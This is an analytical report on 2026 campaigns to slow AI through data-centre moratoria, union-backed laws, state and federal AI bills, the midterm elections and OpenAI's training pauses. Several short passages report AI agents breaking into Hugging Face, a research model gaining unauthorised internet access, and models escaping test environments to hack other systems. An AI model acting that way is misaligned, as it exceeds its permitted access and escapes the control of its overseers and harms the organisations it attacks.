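On 14 July, New York became the first state with a moratorium on large data centres. Under Governor Kathy Hochul's order, the state stopped issuing environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year while it writes new standards, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). Some legislators want stricter rules, and Dalban (2026) reported in December, in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t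 Go Far*, that a bill containing them was on its way to Hochul.

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a national moratorium. Some leading House Democrats also urged one after the November elections. Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the committee that controls which bills reach the floor, was among them.

Those elections were the opponents' biggest success. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 local measures, some of them only advisory, and opponents of data centres won all but one. They lost in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five Ohio communities approved outright bans, and four banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Voters in one Wisconsin community gave themselves a veto over any development costing more than $450 million.

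AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) described anger that crossed party lines, which could be useful to a safety campaign, but this doesn't mean that voters endorsed a slowdown in AI research. Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) attributed the votes against data centers to anger about utility bills and pollution, and noted that Black environmental organisers had been fighting over these issues for years.

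Two organisations have estimated how much construction the opposition affected in 2026. Data Center Watch tracks projects that local opposition blocks or delays. Relae, a company that sells climate services, counts projects that local opposition stops.

| Months of 2026 | Counted by | What happened | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | About $130 billion |
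| April–June | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

The first row comes from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and the second from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Relae leaves out delays, so the fall to 16 projects doesn't mean that opposition faded in the summer. By Relae's count, the number of projects stopped more than doubled from seven in the same quarter of 2025, according to Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026). Local governments refused seven of the 16 projects and stopped four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

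### Whether opponents reduced total capacity

The value of cancelled projects is a poor measure of lost computing power. A developer may announce a large campus before it has secured electricity or customers, or apply in several counties when it means to build in only one. Linklaters reported that by May, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to New York's grid. That is more than the capacity of all the main markets in CBRE's figures, although those figures exclude many sites that technology companies own. Much of the requested capacity would probably never have been built, even without a moratorium.

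Some of the published totals are also doubtful. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) put 2026 cancellations at $260 billion or more. The three quarterly figures in the table add up to $262 billion, so this total may count delayed projects as cancelled. None of the figures shows how many developers later built the same project elsewhere.

Construction has meanwhile kept growing, and reached a record in the first half of 2026, according to CBRE's figures. In October, *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums* (Bousquin, 2026) found that the largest technology companies were still pursuing multibillion-dollar projects. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* mentioned the cancellations but reported a rapid rise in new projects.

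Capacity might have grown even faster without the opposition. The low vacancy rate suggests that demand exceeds supply, and Vincent names local approval as one of the limits on supply, along with power and fibre-optic connections. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, warned in July that as much as half of that year's planned capacity could be late. It would be wrong to attribute all of that to protesters, since electricity shortages can also delay projects.

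Blocking a data centre is more likely to reduce total capacity when developers can find power but not permission to build. If electricity is scarcer than permission, the power that the blocked project would have used goes to the next project in the queue, and total capacity hardly changes. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be 32 gigawatts short of power by 2028, which suggests that electricity may matter more than permission for some time.

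There are signs that data centre developers are relocating within the US. Atlanta now has more data centre space under construction than Northern Virginia, long the largest market. Opposition in Virginia may have contributed, but the figures don't show why developers chose Georgia. Developers may also face opposition in Georgia, which EconoTimes lists, along with Texas, as having a high risk of new restrictions. As more places adopt their own rules, relocating becomes slower and more expensive.

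A national moratorium would stop projects from moving between states but might send them abroad. *Resolved*, a guide for student debaters, argues that most large data centres would move and that companies would build more small ones. Kimball argues in *A data center moratorium would be a gift to China* that a moratorium would put the US at a disadvantage without slowing AI.

Moving abroad is harder than this suggests. *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reported that companies' plans for the United Arab Emirates had run into trouble at about the same time as those for Maine. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips Robins et al.) modelled how companies choose between countries, using factors that included construction costs, taxes and the time a project takes. A long American moratorium would make other countries more attractive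 on time, but companies would still have to find electricity and skilled builders there.

So far, opponents have probably delayed or moved more data centres than they have prevented. Any effect on total capacity will probably come later. EconoTimes reports that most projects due in 2027 are already going ahead, while those planned for 2028 and beyond are more exposed to new rules.

### The division within labour

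Data centres are keeping many construction workers employed, even though they may threaten office jobs. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that private construction other than housing and data centres fell by nearly 8% in the year to June. In July, spending on data centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion and accounted for all the growth in non-residential building. The electricians' union in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of apprentices as a result.

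The building trades unions have become some of the industry's most useful allies. Marc Levy of the Associated Press reported that their members often go to crowded council meetings to answer complaints about data centres, which company executives rarely do. Fortune (2026) reported that the unions also oppose bills in Congress and state legislatures that are hostile to the industry, forcing Democrats to choose between them and progressives. A councillor may find it harder to refuse a local electrician who needs the work than to refuse a technology company.

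Building unions formalised their alliance with the AI industry in 2026. In March, North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI to train construction workers. In April, the coalition announced a labour agreement to build a Michigan campus for OpenAI and the software company Oracle.

Teachers have less to gain from construction, but AFT also works with AI companies. In July 2025 it announced a $23 million academy, funded by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, to train its members to use AI. Weingarten told NOTUS that "clearly we are not anti-technology". Both the partnership and loyalty to the building trades may have made her less willing to support a national moratorium, and nothing she has said shows which mattered more.

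Other unions are more willing to restrict data centre construction. In August 2026, delegates of AFSCME, a large union of public employees, agreed in the resolution *Data Centers* (2026) that the union and its affiliates "should consider supporting state and local moratoriums" to allow time to assess the effects. They were concerned about water, electricity prices, pollution, noise and lost tax revenue. They also wanted data centres to hire local people and pay the area's standard wages.

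| Union or federation | Position in 2026 | What it would slow |
|---|---|---|
| National Nurses United | Joined a walkout for a freeze on AI development | Development |
| AFSCME | Told affiliates to consider backing state and local moratoria | Build-out |
| AFL-CIO | Called for bargaining rights, rules on harmful uses and a stronger safety net | Mainly deployment |
| AFT | Called for national rules but did not support a national data centre moratorium | Mainly deployment |
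| North America's Building Trades Unions | Agreed to train workers and build data centres with AI companies | Nothing |

Mills Rodrigo describes two newspaper articles that made the disagreement public. In August, Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of the Northern Virginia electricians' union, argued in the *New York Times* that people who want to keep using online banking, streaming and AI chatbots should support data centres. In September, Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in the *Guardian* that labour must unite against building data centres because of the technology they make possible.

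Slaiman's argument is a good reason to keep existing data centres running, but it doesn't show that the country needs so many more so quickly. Turner is closer to the safety campaigners, since both want to restrict construction to prevent what companies would do with the chips. But office workers could achieve Turner's aim through strict limits on how employers use AI, and the electricians could then keep building.

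Campaigners could try to win over the building trades by offering other work, such as housing or repairs to the power grid. To match data centre construction at July's rate, that work would have to be worth $78 billion a year. The 3% tax in Greg Casar's bill would raise that much only if AI revenue reached $2.6 trillion. A moratorium on new approvals would not stop projects already under way, so the other work could start gradually, but electricians would have to trust Congress to pay for it.

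### The prospects for a lasting coalition

An optimist can point out that unions and safety campaigners don't need the same motives to act together. An Ohio voter who worries about her electricity bill can help block a data centre that would have been used to train a new model. Unions have defended state laws on AI development, and a safety group has signed a letter about workers' rights. AFSCME's resolution shows that a large union will consider moratoria even though the building trades unions in the same federation oppose them.

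The main reason to doubt that unions and safety campaigners can act together is that companies could satisfy most opponents of data centres without slowing AI. They could pay for new power lines, recycle water, build further from houses and hire union labour, and they can afford the extra cost. New York's planned rules would make developers contribute to upgrading the grid. If residents and public employees then dropped their objections, safety campaigners would be almost alone in opposing the build-out.

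Safety campaigners might do better to ask unions to support limits on training new models than limits on data centres. Data centres divide labour more than any other AI issue, because some union members build them. A limit on training would let electricians finish current projects and let companies use the chips for their existing customers. It could still reduce demand for new data centres later, so the building trades might oppose it too, but their members would have less to lose at first. Unions of office workers would gain less from such a limit.

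So far, the evidence suggests that unions and safety campaigners are more likely to cooperate on particular laws than to form a coalition to slow AI development. Sterri and Skjelbred's plan for a labour-led ban depends on workers turning against AI research, and the nurses' union is the clearest example of a union that has done so. Even then, supporting the walkout required far less of the union than a strike would have.

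A more convincing sign would be a union giving something up to slow development. The building trades could support a limit on training runs, for example, or the AFL-CIO could spend money in the 2028 elections on candidates who want one. The whole federation may take longer to formally change its policy, since its last two conventions were four years apart. Safety groups could show the same commitment by opposing a bill that paused new models but overrode state protections for workers. The hardest test would be whether one side turned down an offer from Congress that gave it most of what it wanted and gave the other side nothing.

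## Which tactics have changed law or company conduct

American state legislatures considered at least 1,093 AI bills in 2025, according to *California's AI Bills Face Final Judgment* (2025), a newsletter from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. With so many bills, almost any campaign group can find a new law that resembles something it asked for. But the law might have passed without the group, for example because a governor wanted to run for president or an accident had frightened people.

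### A test of influence

Four questions help to separate influence from coincidence:

1. What did the campaigners demand?
2. What did the government or company adopt?
3. Do documents, timing or the decision-makers' own accounts connect the two?
4. What else could explain the decision?

Timing is the weakest evidence that a protest changed a company's policy, since the company can make the change a week later for its own reasons. An official record naming the group behind a bill is much stronger evidence of that group's influence. Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike does not count as having changed company conduct, because Anthropic adopted nothing he asked for.

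The same questions apply to lobbying by AI companies and their investors, whose effects are often easier to trace than those of a march. Someone asking these questions can still miss some successes, such as a plan that a company quietly dropped because it expected trouble.

### Workplace laws in California

In 2025, California's unions promoted SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have regulated employers' use of automated systems to make decisions about workers. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. MultiState reported that by the end of that summer, legislators had removed hiring from the bill's general requirements, narrowed its restrictions on employers and limited workers' appeals. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed it, objecting that businesses would have to send notices about even harmless software.

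The unions returned in 2026 with several narrower bills. Newsom signed five of them on 30 September and others earlier that month, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). The table lists the main ones.

| Law | Union sponsors | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Labor Federation, Teamsters | Requires human oversight and supporting evidence when an employer uses AI to discipline or fire someone |
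| SB 951 | Labor Federation | Gives workers more information about layoffs caused by AI, and orders a state study |
| AB 1331 | Labor Federation, Teamsters | Bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms |
| AB 1883 | Labor Federation, Teamsters | Bans AI tools that infer workers' emotions or collect data from their brains |
| AB 1979 | California nurses' union | Keeps clinical decisions with licensed professionals |
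| SB 928 | State university faculty union | Stops California State University from replacing faculty with AI |
| AB 2148 | State teachers' federation | Requires public school employees and contractors to be people |
| AB 1609 | Communications Workers of America | Makes businesses provide a human customer service worker within 15 minutes of a request |

In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside group that proposes or promotes it, so the unions' sponsorship connects them directly to these laws. The unions won less than they first wanted. The original version of AB 1331, for example, covered places such as locker rooms and break rooms as well as bathrooms. Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO said companies had spent millions of dollars trying to defeat the package.

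Politics may also explain why Newsom signed in 2026 what he had refused to sign in 2025. He is a possible presidential candidate, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that potential candidates were rushing to publish AI proposals that September. But this doesn't much reduce the unions' credit. A governor who wants their support in a primary election has good reason to sign their bills, which is one way unions exert influence.

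SB 947, the best-known of the laws, will probably slow the deployment of AI only a little. A manager can still use software to choose whom to fire, as long as a person checks the decision and has other evidence for it. An employer can also still eliminate the job. The laws for teachers and university faculty go further because they forbid replacing these workers with AI. AB 1609 could also protect some call-centre jobs, though a company might meet the 15-minute limit with a much smaller staff if most customers never ask for a person.

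### New Jersey's FAIR Act

New Jersey's unions have put most of their demands into one bill, the Fair AI Regulations Act. The state branch of the AFL-CIO is campaigning for it, and at the end of September its campaign site, FAIR Act NJ (2026), still carried an appeal for supporters to help pass the bill.

Like SB 947, the bill would require human oversight of decisions to fire people. It would also cover hiring, limit productivity quotas set by AI, and stop employers from monitoring workers through their devices after hours. Workers and unions could challenge automated systems. Public employees whose jobs were at risk would get a say in the matter and be offered retraining and displacement benefits. None of the California laws in the table includes such compensation.

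The campaign stresses that the bill "doesn't prohibit AI". If it passed, it would probably slow deployment most in the public sector, where employers would have to consult staff and pay for displacement. A single bill is easier to explain to voters than eight, but opponents can block all of its measures by defeating it, whereas Newsom could have vetoed SB 947 and still signed the other California bills.

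### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Workplace laws don't regulate AI companies' research. The first serious attempt to regulate it in an American state was California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 with the backing of AI safety groups. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes its most disputed provisions, which would have made developers liable for certain catastrophic harms, required them to build in a way to shut their models down completely, and required cloud companies to monitor customers who were developing AI.

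SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, supported the bill, but much of the technology industry opposed it. Newsom vetoed it that September and set up a group of experts to propose something else.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, aimed to implement those experts' recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis written just before the final votes, names three sponsors: Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Unions and Anthropic also supported it. The law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, but it doesn't set a safety standard that models must meet.

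Although SB 1047 failed, the campaign for it led to the expert group, whose report led to SB 53. The committee's analysis shows the industry's influence just as clearly, because it lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns".

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, who wrote the bill, got it through the legislature in June 2025 with support from unions, safety groups and prominent researchers. That version would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators rewrite it. The San Francisco Public Press (2026) found that the provisions carried over from California were about 95% identical to SB 53's text.

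| Provision | SB 53: earlier version → final | RAISE Act: as passed → as rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered by the main rules | Annual revenue above $100 million → $500 million | More than $100 million spent on training → annual revenue above $500 million |
| Largest fine | $10 million → $1 million | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations → $1 million, or $3 million |
| Incidents to report | Included some that had caused no harm → mostly those that cause harm | Included warning signs → mostly incidents that cause harm |
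| Independent audits | From 2030 → none | None → none |
| Ban on releasing unsafe models | None → none | Yes → none |

Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the American Innovators Network, a group opposed to RAISE and backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York that year. The group also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other bills, and Google showed the group's advertisements against RAISE more than six million times. A larger political fund, Leading the Future, attacked Bores, who was running for Congress.

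Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that he and Bores had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations. He said Hochul's office insisted on California's approach and "we could not get them to see our point of view on that". His account supports the claim that lobbying weakened the law, though Hochul might have wanted to match California anyway so that companies faced one set of rules. The bill was weakened even though polls put support at 84% and 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received were in favour.

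The changes to incident reporting matter because the most useful warnings often come before anyone gets hurt. Nobody died when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Under SB 53, such an attack would count as a critical incident only if it caused catastrophic damage, or if a model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe. A company could reasonably argue that the break-in met neither condition.

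Neither law slows development. A company can comply by publishing documents about a model and keep training the next one. Even the original RAISE Act restricted release rather than research, although a company that couldn't sell a model would have had less reason to build it. SB 1047 might have slowed some projects by making developers pay for disasters their models caused.

States have since begun to restore some of what the lobbyists removed. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The rewritten RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours.

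### The defeat of preemption

Congress could preempt all these state laws, meaning it could pass a federal law that overrides them. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to include a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in President Trump's budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium.

An unusually broad coalition opposed the moratorium, including 40 state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors, hundreds of state legislators, unions, child-safety groups and AI safety groups. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had negotiated a five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz, who led the push for the moratorium in the Senate. She abandoned the deal after opponents objected that it still threatened laws protecting children and musicians. She then proposed the amendment that removed the moratorium.

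Her change of mind is good evidence that pressure worked, but the vote makes that pressure look more effective than it was. After the compromise collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had little to gain by defending it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Extinction was also a minor theme in the debate. Safety campaigners helped to win the fight, but governors cared about it because it concerned their own powers, and parents cared because of chatbots.

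Supporters of preemption tried again at the end of 2025 but failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The draft would have left state laws on the use of AI in place, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

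Unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Safety groups also opposed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, advertised against preemption in Trahan's home state. In September, Senate negotiators tried a different bargain that would have let the government block dangerous models but would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

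Two days after that report, ARI, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and many other groups wrote to the Senate asking for binding federal standards that states could exceed (ARI, 2026). By December, the three most serious federal bills on frontier AI, including Trahan's revised one, allowed stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

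The campaign against preemption therefore does well on the first two questions of the test. Trahan had also faced direct pressure over the provision she later dropped. But by the time she dropped it, Democrats had won the November elections and Obernolte was no longer formally attached to her bill, so she also had less need to compromise with Republicans. Preserving state laws doesn't slow AI by itself, though it leaves states free to pass laws that do.

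### A law that speeds up construction

Opponents of data centres did better in local votes than in Congress this autumn. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, but little more than two weeks later, on 19 November, the Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) by 62 votes to 33. The bill mainly changes how the government approves energy projects and other infrastructure, though it is sometimes mistaken for another attempt to override state AI laws. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that fifteen Democrats supported it, including their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer.

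Congress had passed the law by 1 December, and Trump had signed it by 3 December. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, described it as a major boost for the AI boom.

The campaign No Dirty Data Center Deal asked Congress not to pass the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act before the newly elected members took their seats. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) objected that the bill would override some of the few powers that local, state and tribal authorities have over technology companies. Opponents failed to stop or delay the bill.

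They may have affected its terms, though. The law requires federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. Senator Martin Heinrich, a sponsor, promoted it as a way to make data centres "pay their fair share". His office estimated that they would contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, $35 billion more than under existing policy. Anger about electricity bills is the most likely reason for the payment requirement, although Heinrich and his colleagues introduced the legislation in September, before the ballots.

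An extra $35 billion over ten years is $3.5 billion a year, about 4.5% of what companies were spending on data centre construction at July's rate. They can easily afford that in return for faster approvals. The payments may also shrink, because on 3 December the Senate passed a follow-up bill, S. 5848, that would exempt data centres used mainly for internet access and other communications. Johnson (2026), in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*, reported that the environmental law group Earthjustice had warned the exemption might cover cloud computing and AI services such as ChatGPT. He expected the House to vote on the bill around 8 December.

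### Federal bills to slow development

A few bills would slow development directly. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which comes closer than any other to what PauseAI and Irreplaceable want. The bill has three main parts:

- **A permanent ban on superintelligence**, defined as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
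- **A temporary pause** on developing the most advanced AI, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules.
- **Federal approval** before a company could release an advanced system to the public.

Fortune reported that some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. The new department would also work towards an international ban, but the American pause would start without one. That exposes the bill to the argument about China, and Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry had made that objection.

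The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify the system's own functions. Read literally, the ban might cover models that companies already sell, since those can deceive people. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI, so the department would have to decide how much deception would make a system illegal.

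Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who said extinction or something close to it was the most likely outcome of the present course. Not every safety group endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but said "a more measured approach" was necessary. The sponsors already agreed with the campaigners, so the bill doesn't show that anyone changed a legislator's mind.

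The SAFE AI Act is less drastic and has a better chance of passing. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed too dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models caused other people.

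The draft would also allow a federal testing centre, CAISI, to make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they put into new models. Hashim and colleagues think this would let the government forbid fully automated AI research. No other provision in a bipartisan bill comes as close to the pacing that Dario Amodei proposed in September. But officials could choose not to use the power, and most of the bill would take effect only 18 months after passage, which would be September 2028 if Congress passed it in March 2027. The power to issue emergency orders halting a dangerous model would take effect almost immediately.

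The sponsors explained their reasons in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Beyer cited "recent AI incidents and the growing chorus of warnings from experts". Neither mentioned marches or job losses. Their explanations support Cappelen and his co-authors, who thought accidents could lead to restrictions on AI, more than Sterri and Skjelbred, who expected unemployment to do so.

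Two other bills belong to the same group. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which would mostly turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but would not set binding safety standards. Both bills mainly regulate release, so they would slow development only if companies expected their models to be blocked.

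None of these four bills is law, and any that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 will expire. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress.

### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim judged that AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. He still expected Congress to pass a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027.

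Hashim reasoned that Democrats, who seemed likely to hold 56 Senate seats, would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. He also thought members of Congress would be less afraid of the AI industry's money, because Leading the Future had lost its important races while groups that favoured regulation had done well.

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts total spending by AI-focused political groups at $72.3 million. Groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million, and those that wanted lighter ones spent $27.9 million. Much of the money behind stricter rules also came from the industry. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

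Public First's results suggest that the Democratic wave mattered more than the spending. The group backed candidates from both parties. The four Democrats whom Gage names all won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, but only one of the five Republicans did. If the money or the safety message had been decisive, the Republicans should have done better. Two other groups spent against a total of ten candidates, all of whom lost, but most of those were also Republicans.

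In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim's judgement could still be right, because voters can name many major factors, and a Democrat who dislikes data centres would usually have voted for a Democrat anyway.

The elections may still have influenced politicians who believe that AI cost their opponents votes. In October, before the elections, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that industry groups were already changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Anthropic's lobbying seems less bold than its public warnings. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the company had been circulating a draft bill that was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

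Two facts weigh against Hashim's optimism. Trump would have to sign any bill, and in September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. BAAJA's passage also showed that many Democrats who promise tougher rules for AI will vote to build its power supply.

### OpenAI's pauses

PauseAI's founding demand was that companies stop training more powerful models, and in 2026 OpenAI briefly did so. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), the company announced on 18 August a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

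OpenAI's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), attributes the second pause to a research model gaining limited access to the internet. That is a more direct cause than campaigning, although the pause began less than two weeks after Jacob Coxon's warning had brought PauseAI UK tens of thousands of sign-ups. The company resumed once it had changed its safeguards. It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

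Those changes fit the incident much better than they fit the campaigners' demands. PauseAI wants all companies to stop until governments agree on rules, whereas OpenAI stopped alone, for 11 days, to fix a particular problem. A company has obvious reasons to do that even without protests, since a model that escapes its control could lead to lawsuits and lost customers.

Public attention may have made OpenAI more cautious. After the attack on Hugging Face, another accident would have been much more embarrassing for the company, and OpenAI's employees were more willing to speak out. If so, employees and journalists deserve some credit, and protesters perhaps a little, but no document or statement by the company's leaders supports giving them more.

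The pauses slowed development by a few weeks at most. The first pause covered only part of the training, and researchers could plan experiments or analyse old results during both.

The case that campaigners had influence is slightly stronger for outside testing. The September letter to the Senate asked for mandatory independent audits, and a White House body called the SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. But Amodei had also promised to admit outside evaluators, and the summer's accidents gave the White House its own reasons to want them. The audits will slow development only if someone acts on a bad result.

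### The lawsuit over a slowdown

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, but each company may decide on its own to produce less. The subscribers therefore need evidence that the companies made a deal, and similar speeches are weak evidence of one. They would also have to explain why Anthropic had sped up its AI development by November, as ABC News reported. OpenAI paused in September, two days after the subscribers sued, but a company that stops alone to fix its own safeguards is not carrying out an agreement with its rivals.

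The lawsuit could still make a real slowdown harder. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, most experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Without an exemption or guidance, a cautious lawyer may advise a company not to discuss the pace of research with its competitors. Campaigners who want several companies to stop together may therefore need a law even if the companies are willing.

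### What each result slows

| Case | Status in early December 2026 | Evidence that campaigners influenced it | What it slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's workplace laws | Signed in September 2026 | Strong: unions sponsored the bills | Deployment, mostly in a few occupations |
| New Jersey's FAIR Act | Pending | Strong on content: it is a union bill | Deployment, if passed |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Strong on content, and it led to SB 53 | Neither |
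| SB 53 | In force | Strong, but industry lobbying weakened it | Neither |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Strong, but industry lobbying probably weakened it | Neither |
| Defeat of preemption | Senate vote in July 2025; later attempts have also failed | Strong for a broad coalition, in which safety groups were one part | Neither, but it protects state laws |
| BAAJA | Signed by 3 December 2026 | Opponents lost, but anger over bills probably shaped the payments | Neither: it speeds up construction |
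| Sanders–Casar bill | Not enacted | Weak: its sponsors already agreed with campaigners | Development, if passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Moderate: sponsors cite accidents and experts' warnings | Development, if passed and if officials use the power |
| OpenAI's pauses | Over | Weak: the September pause followed a safety failure | Development, by a few weeks at most |
| Lawsuit over a slowdown | Filed in September 2026 | None | Neither, but it may deter companies from slowing down together |
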